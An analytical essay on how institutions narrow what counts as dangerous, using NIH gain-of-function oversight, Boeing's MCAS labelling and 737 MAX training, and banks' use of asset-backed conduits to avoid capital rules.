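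The condition was a reasonable response to uncertainty because it let the work continue while promising an early warning. But that warning had to come from EcoHealth, which would have faced the consequences of giving it. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes how the arrangement failed. NIH gave EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply. EcoHealth submitted its progress report for the fifth year of one grant late, and NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the due date. When NIH read the report, it concluded that the growth had met the benchmark and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately.

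EcoHealth said it had submitted the report on time. It started uploading the report to NIH's website in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that it finished that month. EcoHealth also denied that the experiment showed enhanced growth. The auditors did not try to settle this scientific question and relied on NIH's evaluation.

The inspector general concluded that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research more effectively, but did not find that it had misclassified the grant. She recommended that NIH check whether staff at its infectious disease institute were following a policy to "err on the side of inclusion" when considering referrals. NIH generally agreed with her recommendations.

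NIH's classification was defensible under the 2017 text. The definition required that a virus would probably both spread easily among people and make many of them seriously ill, and faster growth in a laboratory shows neither. But the definition also made it easy to leave out a poorly understood virus, because if nobody knew how it would behave in people, staff could honestly say they did not anticipate a pandemic threat. Uncertainty therefore made review less likely, whereas Anthropic had treated its uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 as a reason for stricter safeguards. A policy of erring on the side of inclusion should have offset this, but NIH's own staff had to apply it.

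Senator Scott complained in a letter that the HHS group never reviewed the grant before NIH awarded it. This is unfair as a criticism of the first award, which NIH made in 2014, more than three years before the group existed. It is a stronger criticism of NIH's later decisions to continue the funding. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025, mainly for failures in reporting and oversight.

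### The proposals to widen the category

In early 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the government, proposed a wider definition after finding that the existing one could miss some research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (NSABB 2023). The board wanted to include pathogens of moderate transmissibility or virulence if they could seriously threaten public health or national security, and to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also wanted reviewers to consider what a project might produce, whatever experimental method it used, which would make it harder for researchers to avoid review by describing their method differently.

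The board also criticised P3CO's procedure for giving researchers and their institutions too small a role in identifying dangerous work, although they usually know most about it and are the first to see an unexpected result. Giving them a formal role has a drawback, since they also bear the burden of the review. But a scientist who has to make a written judgement is easier to hold responsible than one who submits an application and leaves the question to the agency.

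The government adopted much of this in a policy published in May 2024. A pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent to be covered if it could spread widely and cause moderate disease. The strictest category, Category 2, could include work that began with a pathogen of no pandemic potential if researchers reasonably expected the result to have it, according to a guide from Texas Tech University. Surveillance was "not typically" subject to this oversight, a looser exclusion than the one in P3CO. Researchers had to assess their own projects and reassess them if they got unexpected results. NIH had to approve a plan to reduce the risks before work within the policy's scope could begin or continue.

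These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement, and two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. It is therefore unknown how well the rules would have worked.

### From review to prohibition

The executive order told agencies to end or suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." In its *Implementation Update* of 7 May 2025, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work and asked scientists to check their existing projects for it. In June, NIH added that it would grant no exceptions to the termination or suspension of projects that met the definition. The 2014 pause had allowed exceptions, and NIH had granted them to almost half the projects it halted.

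The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research on a biological agent meets the policy's definition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

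The seven outcomes are almost the same as a list in the 2017 framework. HHS had told its review group to take "extra care" with projects likely to produce one of them, but only if the funding agency had already referred the project. The new policy instead bases its prohibitions on the list, and applies it to any microorganism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or equipment. The 2017 list also exempted work that disrupted immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 definition leaves out that exemption, though a footnote says officials should weigh the benefits of research on medical countermeasures.

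| Rule | Agents covered | What brought a project into the category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Virus likely to become more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new funding |
| P3CO, 2017 | Any pathogen | Result likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | HHS review before funding |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen | Result likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease | Institutional and federal review |
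| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent or toxin | One of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow | Prohibition, or review if the outcome is only a possibility |

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes can still be funded, but only after a new independent body recommends it and confirms that it doesn't meet the definition of prohibited work. The body should normally answer within 90 days. A project needs this review only if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, and the government prohibits it only if they see a "substantial risk". The policy gives no number for either phrase. If reviewers took them to mean 2% and 20%, for example, a project with a 19% chance would face a delay and one with a 21% chance would lose its funding. Applicants near the 20% threshold would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower estimate.

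The scientist who leads a project still classifies it first, but now has to sign a statement, which an official at the institution certifies. The funding agency must look for dangerous projects that applicants missed. Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare their work is not dangerous. Someone who makes a deliberately false statement can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

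As a rough calculation, suppose a laboratory depends on one federal grant, and an audit always exposes a false statement and leads to the loss of five years' funding. If an honest answer would delay the work by three months, lying saves a quarter of a year's funding, so the expected loss from lying exceeds the gain once the chance of an audit is above 5%. If an honest answer would instead lose the laboratory a four-year grant, the chance of an audit must be above 80%, far more than the permitted audit rate. The penalties are therefore likely to do much more to make scientists accept a review than to make them admit that their work is prohibited.

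Penalties can also make people too cautious. A researcher who fails to recognise and report that a project has become dangerous may lose the same funding as one who lies. Some researchers will avoid useful work they think is safe because it might look dangerous to an auditor. In the earlier model, the penalty raises L, the researcher's own loss, and can push the researcher's cutoff for avoiding or reviewing a project below society's.

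Oversight still depends on federal funding, but it now covers more research. An institution that receives federal funding for life sciences must now report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that it pays for from other sources. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks. Moving a project from a university to such a company could therefore avoid the prohibition without making the project any safer. The government says it needs new legislation to close this gap.

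Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish detailed instructions. A week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for guidance from the agencies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had said in July that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready.

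### What a wide definition costs

Many virologists and other microbiologists object that wide definitions stop harmless and useful work. Ordinary research on infectious disease often involves the listed outcomes, because scientists studying how a microbe resists a drug or evades the immune system may have to work with versions that do. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down research in the 2026 policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investment in safe facilities and training instead of prohibition, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

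The projects that NIH paused in 2025 are the best evidence for the objection. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that 40 of them remained on hold in September 2026 and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so most such projects are unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen. If these descriptions are right, the definition, or the way officials applied it, covered much work that was not dangerous enough to need the review.

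The wider deterrent effect is harder to measure, because a scientist who decides not to apply for a grant leaves no record. The article on 虎嗅网 also quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease. The government denies any such aim. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that will not impede basic research or prohibit essential medical products.

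Critics on both sides doubt whether the standard is clear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long argued for stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, said in the same article that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Its reach depends almost entirely on whether a project "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Officials could interpret that phrase to cover most research on infectious disease or very little of it, and scientists may not be able to tell in advance which interpretation officials will use.

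A strong argument for wider review is that an accident with a pandemic pathogen could kill people far from the laboratory who never agreed to the experiment and gained nothing from it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director argued that such research can "significantly endanger American lives". A narrow definition also relies on scientists to predict what their experiments are meant to discover, so some dangerous projects will not look dangerous beforehand.

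This argument supports a wide review much better than a wide prohibition. A 90-day committee review would modestly delay a tuberculosis project, while the 40 paused projects have been waiting since 2025. P3CO sent three grants to review in more than seven years, which is probably too few given how much borderline work NIH funded. The executive order stopped at least 40 projects in its first year, including some that a competent reviewer could have cleared in an afternoon.

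## The Boeing 737 MAX and the avoidance of simulator training

Unlike the NIH staff, who could only guess how much trouble a referral would cause, Boeing could put a dollar figure on the classification it wanted to avoid, because it had promised a large customer money if pilots could not move easily from the old 737 to the new 737 MAX. Boeing employees then planned to describe new flight-control software as an addition to older software. This is relabelling, one of the four ways to narrow what counts as dangerous. The new software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

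### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to update the 737, a 1960s design, because it thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft. The new engines were too large to fit in the old position under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes how this affected the plane's handling. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust tended to push the nose up further, which could lead to a stall. In one test manoeuvre the control column also lost resistance where federal rules require a smooth feel.

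Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor reading showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

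### What simulator training would have cost

When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much "differences training" pilots of the older version need. This training has five levels, A to E. At Level A, pilots may only have to read a bulletin. Level B adds lectures, videos or computer lessons, followed by a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG), to need at most 16 hours of Level B training.

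Simulator sessions are expensive for airlines, and some of Boeing's customers had no suitable simulators. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*, Boeing saw early on that avoiding simulator training would be a huge advantage in selling the MAX. In a July 2014 press release, two years before the FAA decided the question, Boeing said that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

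Southwest Airlines was the MAX's first American customer. Boeing's *Supplemental Agreement No. 20* (2023), a later amendment, dates their purchase agreement to 13 December 2011. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the agreement's training term in two ways. In its summary, Boeing had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. In its chapter on training, Boeing owed $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably for any reason, and also had to reimburse training costs beyond ten hours. On the second description, a simulator requirement would have triggered the $1 million only if it kept pilots from switching between the two. At $1 million per aircraft, Boeing could have lost up to $391 million on Southwest's 200 firm orders and 191 options.

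The training target also influenced the design. In February 2013 a Boeing employee warned colleagues that a synthetic airspeed indicator, which gives pilots a computed speed to compare with the measured one, would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". Management rejected the indicator partly for this reason and partly because of its cost.

### The 2013 plan

In May 2013 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, listed a change caused by MCAS among the risks to the target of Level B training. Later that month a group of employees discussed what to call the system. An entry in Boeing's compliance database recorded the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", and a proposal to drop the name MCAS and cover the system under "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an existing function that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

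The group kept the name MCAS for internal use but decided to present the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. According to the minutes, dated 7 June, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

The description was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing also had a precedent in a military tanker, where it had treated an earlier version of MCAS as a similar kind of function. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR, 2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that these differences made the MAX version novel and that Boeing should have highlighted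 this to the FAA's technical staff.

Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly identified the system to regulators by name and as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which called it new. The label still seems to have affected how closely the FAA examined MCAS. Specialists wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS. JATR thought that staff who fully understood the system would probably have required one, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main pitch control.

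### The hazard rating

Boeing also had to rate how dangerous an unintended MCAS activation would be. It chose "major" for normal flight and "hazardous" for the tight turns used for testing. Under the rules for large airliners, a major failure must occur less often than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

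Boeing based these ratings on the assumption that pilots would treat the failure as a runaway stabilizer and react within about four seconds. A runaway stabilizer is a known emergency in which pilots cut electrical power to the stabilizer. In a simulator in November 2012, one Boeing test pilot did so with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether the rating should be raised, since not all pilots would recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing kept "hazardous" because it assumed pilots would be trained to recognise a runaway and would work as a team.

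FAA guidance also assumed that pilots would react quickly, so the rating may have been an honest mistake. But a faulty sensor sets off several other alarms at once, and Boeing's simulator tests did not include these alarms. JATR recommended that the FAA re-examine its assumed response times for emergencies with cascading failures and multiple alarms.

### A stronger system under the old label

MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

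The program's leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. A few hours later the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing said that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fit the first design but not the one approved that morning. The FAA official who agreed to the deletion worked in the group that evaluates pilot training and did not know about the redesign.

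| Fact about MCAS | What the FAA knew before it certified the MAX in March 2017 |
|---|---|
| It existed | Yes, though Boeing presented it as an addition to Speed Trim |
| It now worked at low speed | Boeing told some staff, and some saw it in test flights; the official who approved the deletion did not know |
| A test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react | No record that Boeing shared this |
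| A Boeing engineer had worried about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The engineer did not tell the FAA |
| Boeing had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign | Boeing acknowledged this in December 2018, after the first crash |

In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours. A month later Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop that training. *Behind the Lion Air Crash* (Glanz, Creswell and colleagues, 2022) reported that European officials first disagreed with the FAA about training but then went along, while Brazil required airlines to make pilots familiar with the change.

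Some airlines wanted more training than the FAA required. In June 2017 Forkner persuaded one carrier not to use simulators, and later boasted to a colleague that such efforts saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". According to Aviation Week, Boeing fought a proposal by Lion Air for simulator training.

### Who could object

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, called authorised representatives, whom the company pays but who are supposed to act in the regulator's interest. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, weeks before certification.

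A practical argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and one of them did spot the main danger. In December 2015 this engineer, an authorised representative, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, the same engineer raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation, but colleagues concluded that pilots could cope and that no redesign was necessary. At least four authorised representatives knew of the ten-second test. None of them seems to have told the FAA about it, and no rule specifically required them to.

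In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives could object, but mostly to colleagues working under the same deadlines. FAA specialists had more independence but saw only parts of the system, and their managers could overrule them. On a separate MAX issue, protecting the rudder cable from engine debris, FAA management certified the design against the recommendations of at least 18 agency officials.

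### The crashes and the investigations

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The same aircraft had survived the same fault the day before, because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. Knowing what to do could therefore save an aircraft, though a standard simulator course might not have taught it.

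In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In January 2019 Boeing argued that pilots needed only Level A training on MCAS. The FAA warned on 1 March that the revised software might require more than Level A training. Nine days later Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

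The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and what it called grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in June 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA had not examined it in detail. In a second report in February 2021, he concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and delegation had hindered its oversight. Yet the FAA's own draft review after the first crash identified no violations of its rules, and the system had allowed most of the narrowing of what counted as dangerous.

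### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The government based that penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding full simulator training.

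The charge would have lapsed after three years, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including a second penalty of $243.6 million. The judge dismissed the case without a conviction in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

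Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. In November 2016 he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was active at low speed in a simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of training material. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022.

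### What the documents show about motive

The documents establish that in 2013 Boeing employees chose a description of MCAS partly to avoid more certification work and training. The minutes give this as the reason, and Teal told investigators that Level B training was a "design objective".

The claim that anyone removed MCAS from the manual to hide its new power is an inference. The committee could not determine whether Forkner knew of the redesign when he wrote to the FAA that morning, and found it hard to say whether Boeing's conduct was deliberate deception or poor judgement. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, said the aim was to avoid burdening pilots with unnecessary details. It is also uncertain whether the FAA would have required simulator training if it had known everything.

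The 2013 label was defensible because MCAS was then a weak system that rarely activated. The clearer failure came in 2016, when MCAS became much more powerful and nobody reconsidered what to call it, how dangerous its failure was or what pilots should know. An organisation can therefore narrow a category by leaving an old label on something that has changed.

Avoiding simulator training was probably a bad bet even for Boeing, which by January 2020 put the cost of the crisis at $18.6 billion. Boeing could have owed Southwest at most $391 million for requiring the training, so requiring it was worthwhile if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing the $18.6 billion loss. If Boeing had needed to give a similar discount of $1 million per plane on all of its roughly 5,000 orders, the cutoff would have been about 27%. But the employees who chose the wording would have paid almost none of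 the $18.6 billion, and the company rewarded its staff for securing Level B. In January 2020, Boeing accepted the costly label and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### What changed after 2020

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with simulator training and a redesigned MCAS that compares both sensors and activates only once per event. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing also had to make a small fix to address the effects of the old label, ensuring that the pilots' checklist for a Speed Trim failure covered MCAS.

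In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, whether or not they call it new. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and must check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates decisions on critical systems. These rules would have made the 2013 plan much less useful.

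One provision bars a manufacturer from offering buyers rebates tied to training until the FAA has set the training requirements for a new aircraft. Until then, any promise about training must also carry a clear disclaimer. This rules out a contract term like Southwest's. But airlines can still pay more for an aircraft that their pilots can fly after a short course, so the manufacturer gains from a low training level.

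This pressure soon reappeared. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX lacked such a system and were still uncertified. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if the whole family had the same cockpit. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for those versions, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the entire fleet. Boeing's argument has some merit, but a common cockpit also lets airlines avoid retraining their pilots.

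## Bank capital rules and the assets moved outside them

Before 2008, banks moved more than a trillion dollars of assets beyond the reach of most capital rules. Their regulators knew about it and had approved the exemption, whereas the FAA's training staff didn't know how powerful Boeing's software had become under its old label. Economists have since measured how much the banks moved and saved, and identified who bore the losses, which makes this the best-measured case of perimeter arbitrage.

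### What capital costs a bank

A bank pays for its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, known as capital. The owners lose first when loans go bad, so a bank with more capital is less likely to pass losses on to depositors or taxpayers. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, an international agreement among bank supervisors, a bank needs capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Ordinary business loans count in full towards that total, while safer assets count for less. A bank with $1 billion of ordinary business loans needs $80 million of capital for them.

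Owners expect a higher return than short-term lenders. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) assumes a difference of 5 percentage points, so the $80 million costs an extra $4 million a year. The sensitive category here is the assets a bank must hold capital against, and the bank saves that $4 million a year if it can keep the loans out of that category.

### How a conduit worked

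A conduit was a separate company that a bank set up to buy assets such as mortgages, customers' unpaid bills or securities based on them. It raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. This paper was debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The assets typically took three to five years to pay off, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors thought the paper was safe because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

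The amount of capital American regulators required depended on the type of guarantee a bank gave investors. Under a credit guarantee, the bank would repay investors whatever the assets were worth, and it needed as much capital as if the assets were on its own balance sheet. A liquidity guarantee committed the bank to repay them only if the assets were not already in default. Regulators regarded this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash and required no capital for it if the guarantee lasted a year or less.

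But the banks helped define "default". The contracts usually said a default occurred when the assets' credit rating fell below investment grade or late payments rose above a set rate. Both happen slowly, while half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who expected trouble could take their money back before anyone declared a default, which left the bank with the bad assets. A liquidity guarantee therefore protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee.

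The table shows how much capital an American bank needed for $1 billion of ordinary assets under the rules in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), which four regulators published in the Federal Register.

| Arrangement | Share of the $1 billion that counted | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's balance sheet | 100% | $80 million |
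| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee longer than one year | 50% | $40 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of one year or less, before the 2004 rule | 0% | Nothing |
| The same guarantee after the 2004 rule | 10% | $8 million |

For top-rated securities, which carried a risk weight of 20%, the bank needed $16 million in capital if it held them on its balance sheet and $1.6 million if it backed them with a short liquidity guarantee under the new rule, which was still a saving of 90%. Before 2004, extending a guarantee one day past the one-year limit raised the capital required for ordinary assets from nothing to $40 million.

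### The exemption of 2004

The energy company Enron, which failed in 2001, had hidden debts in companies much like conduits. The American accounting standards board responded in January 2003 by telling firms to include such a company in their own accounts if they bore most of its risks or received most of its rewards. Under the existing capital rules, many banks would have needed full capital for their conduits as a result. The amount of conduit paper had been growing quickly, but it stayed flat from late 2001 to late 2004.

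The bank regulators prevented most of that increase. In July 2004 they permanently let banks leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted total, arguing that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure". They acknowledged that a liquidity guarantee carries credit risk, because a bank may have to buy assets at the first sign of trouble. They had proposed to count 20% of each short guarantee. Of the 13 comment letters they received on their proposals, seven objected that 20% was too high, and six of those suggested between 5% and 10%. The regulators settled on 10%. They also let the guarantees cover assets up to 90 days overdue, up from the 60 they had first proposed.

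Some of the arguments for 10% were about danger. Short guarantees had caused few losses, and bank examiners found that 10% was closer to the capital that banks set aside internally for these guarantees. But a record of few losses is little guide to what happens when investors abandon the whole market at once, and banks base their internal figures on the losses they expect to bear themselves, which may be much smaller than society's. Another argument, that American banks would be at a disadvantage against foreign ones, was only about cost.

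The rule formally widened the category of exposures that required capital, because short guarantees had previously needed none. Other short-term commitments stayed at zero (Federal Register, 2004, text for savings associations). But the accounting change had threatened to raise the share that counted to 100%, and the regulators' rule counted nine-tenths less than that. Once the threat had passed, the market grew again, and commercial banks' conduit paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

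Acharya and colleagues estimate from a few banks' accounts that a conduit earned about 0.1% of its assets a year, assuming no running costs, or $1 million on $1 billion. Holding full capital would have cost the bank $4 million a year, for a loss of $3 million. At the 10% rate, capital cost $0.4 million, which left a profit of $0.6 million. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that most conduits were worth running only because of the exemption.

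### Who used conduits and who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues collected rating agency reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009, covering nearly the whole market. They combined these with records of about 778,000 sales of commercial paper and the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. The market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the market for US Treasury bills. At the start of 2007, commercial banks sponsored 74% of the paper. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it, and credit guarantees covered only 13%.

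Citigroup was the largest sponsor, with $93 billion of conduit paper against $91 billion of core capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion against $31 billion. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets used liquidity-guaranteed conduits more, as one would expect if they wanted to save capital. A bank whose equity ratio was one standard deviation lower tended to have more conduit paper, by about 10% of its equity, a large difference given that the average was 25%.

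These banks might simply have liked the investments. To check, the researchers looked at conduits with credit guarantees, which offered the same investments without the capital saving, and found no such relationship. But the average bank's credit-guaranteed paper came to less than 2% of its equity, and a similar pattern would be hard to detect in such small amounts. Spain and Portugal provide better evidence. Their regulators required the same capital for conduit assets as for balance-sheet assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

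The test of who held the risk came on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the rate conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the central bank's benchmark rate. By December, investors had cut their holdings of conduit paper to $833 billion.

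Most of those investors lost nothing. By the end of 2008, 97.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had been repaid or belonged to conduits that were still operating normally, and no paper with a liquidity or credit guarantee had defaulted. Nobody published the total losses on the assets, so Acharya and colleagues calculated what the losses would be if the assets fell 5% or 15% in value.

| Assumed loss on conduit assets | Borne by sponsors | Borne by investors |
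|---|---|---|
| 5% | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | $204 billion | $5.2 billion |

Total losses on conduit assets are uncertain. State Street, an American bank, reported losses equal to nearly 23% of its conduit assets, but many conduits held safer loans. The sponsors' share of the losses is much more certain, because it can be worked out from which conduits defaulted. Sponsors, most of them commercial banks, bore about 97% of the losses whether the total was high or low.

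A bank that sells its loans outright no longer needs capital for them, because the buyer bears any losses. Banks that used conduits got most of the capital relief of a sale but kept nearly all the risk. Investors also treated the two kinds of guarantee alike during the run: conduits with liquidity guarantees could borrow about as easily as those with credit guarantees. The tenfold difference in required capital therefore depended much more on what the guarantee was called than on the risk to the bank.

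The 30 largest bank sponsors would have needed about $69 billion more capital, only 6% of what they had. But Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, would have needed 80% more. It could not honour its guarantees and became the first bank to need a rescue, eight days after the run began. Acharya and colleagues concede that an 8% requirement would not have covered every possible loss, but they think its main effect would have been to discourage banks from setting up conduits at all.

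### The boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart argues in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that any regulation strict enough to matter puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside the rules. Tightening the rules increases the disadvantage, so more business moves.

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that Goodhart wrote with four other economists after the crisis, describes how money moves across the regulatory boundary in booms and panics. During a boom, money flows to the less regulated side because returns are higher there. In a panic, it moves back to the protected side, and the firms it leaves have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which spreads the losses. A boundary can therefore make a crisis worse as well as hide its causes.

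The report gives several reasons to doubt that forbidding banks to own or support anything outside the regulatory boundary would work. A foreign bank could provide the support instead, or hedge funds could jointly set up an institution to serve them. Once enough voters have savings on the unregulated side, politicians will protect that side too, as happened with American money market funds. Some boundary will always remain, because regulating everything would be incompatible with a market economy and regulating nothing would be politically unacceptable.

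The economists suggest deciding which institutions are too important to fail and letting each choose between stricter supervision and shrinking. They expect most hedge funds to stay just below any size limit and welcome this, because a fund that has really become smaller does less damage if it fails. They acknowledge one weakness, which is that many small funds may all make the same bet.

They also tell supervisors to study how firms are trying to avoid each new rule, since a complete lack of avoidance may mean the rule has no effect. The regulators of 2004 had plenty of warning about avoidance, because a rating agency had explained in a public guide the year before that conduits let banks finance customers without holding extra capital.

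### The repairs after 2008

The United States had a second capital rule that could have covered the conduits. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. At a minimum of 3%, a bank needs $30 million of capital for $1 billion of assets, whether it holds government bonds or risky loans. In 2004 the regulators refused a request to exempt conduits from the leverage ratio because they wanted to keep it as a simple check on the risk-weighted rules.

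But the leverage ratio was calculated from a bank's balance sheet, and the bank could keep a conduit off it by selling the conduit's "expected loss" to an outside investor. Expected losses were tiny because defaults had been rare, so notes worth about 0.1% of the assets were enough. By selling $1 million of these notes, a bank could remove $1 billion of assets from its leverage ratio calculation and still bear almost all the loss in a crisis. Citibank restructured two large conduits that had about $93 billion of commercial paper, and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

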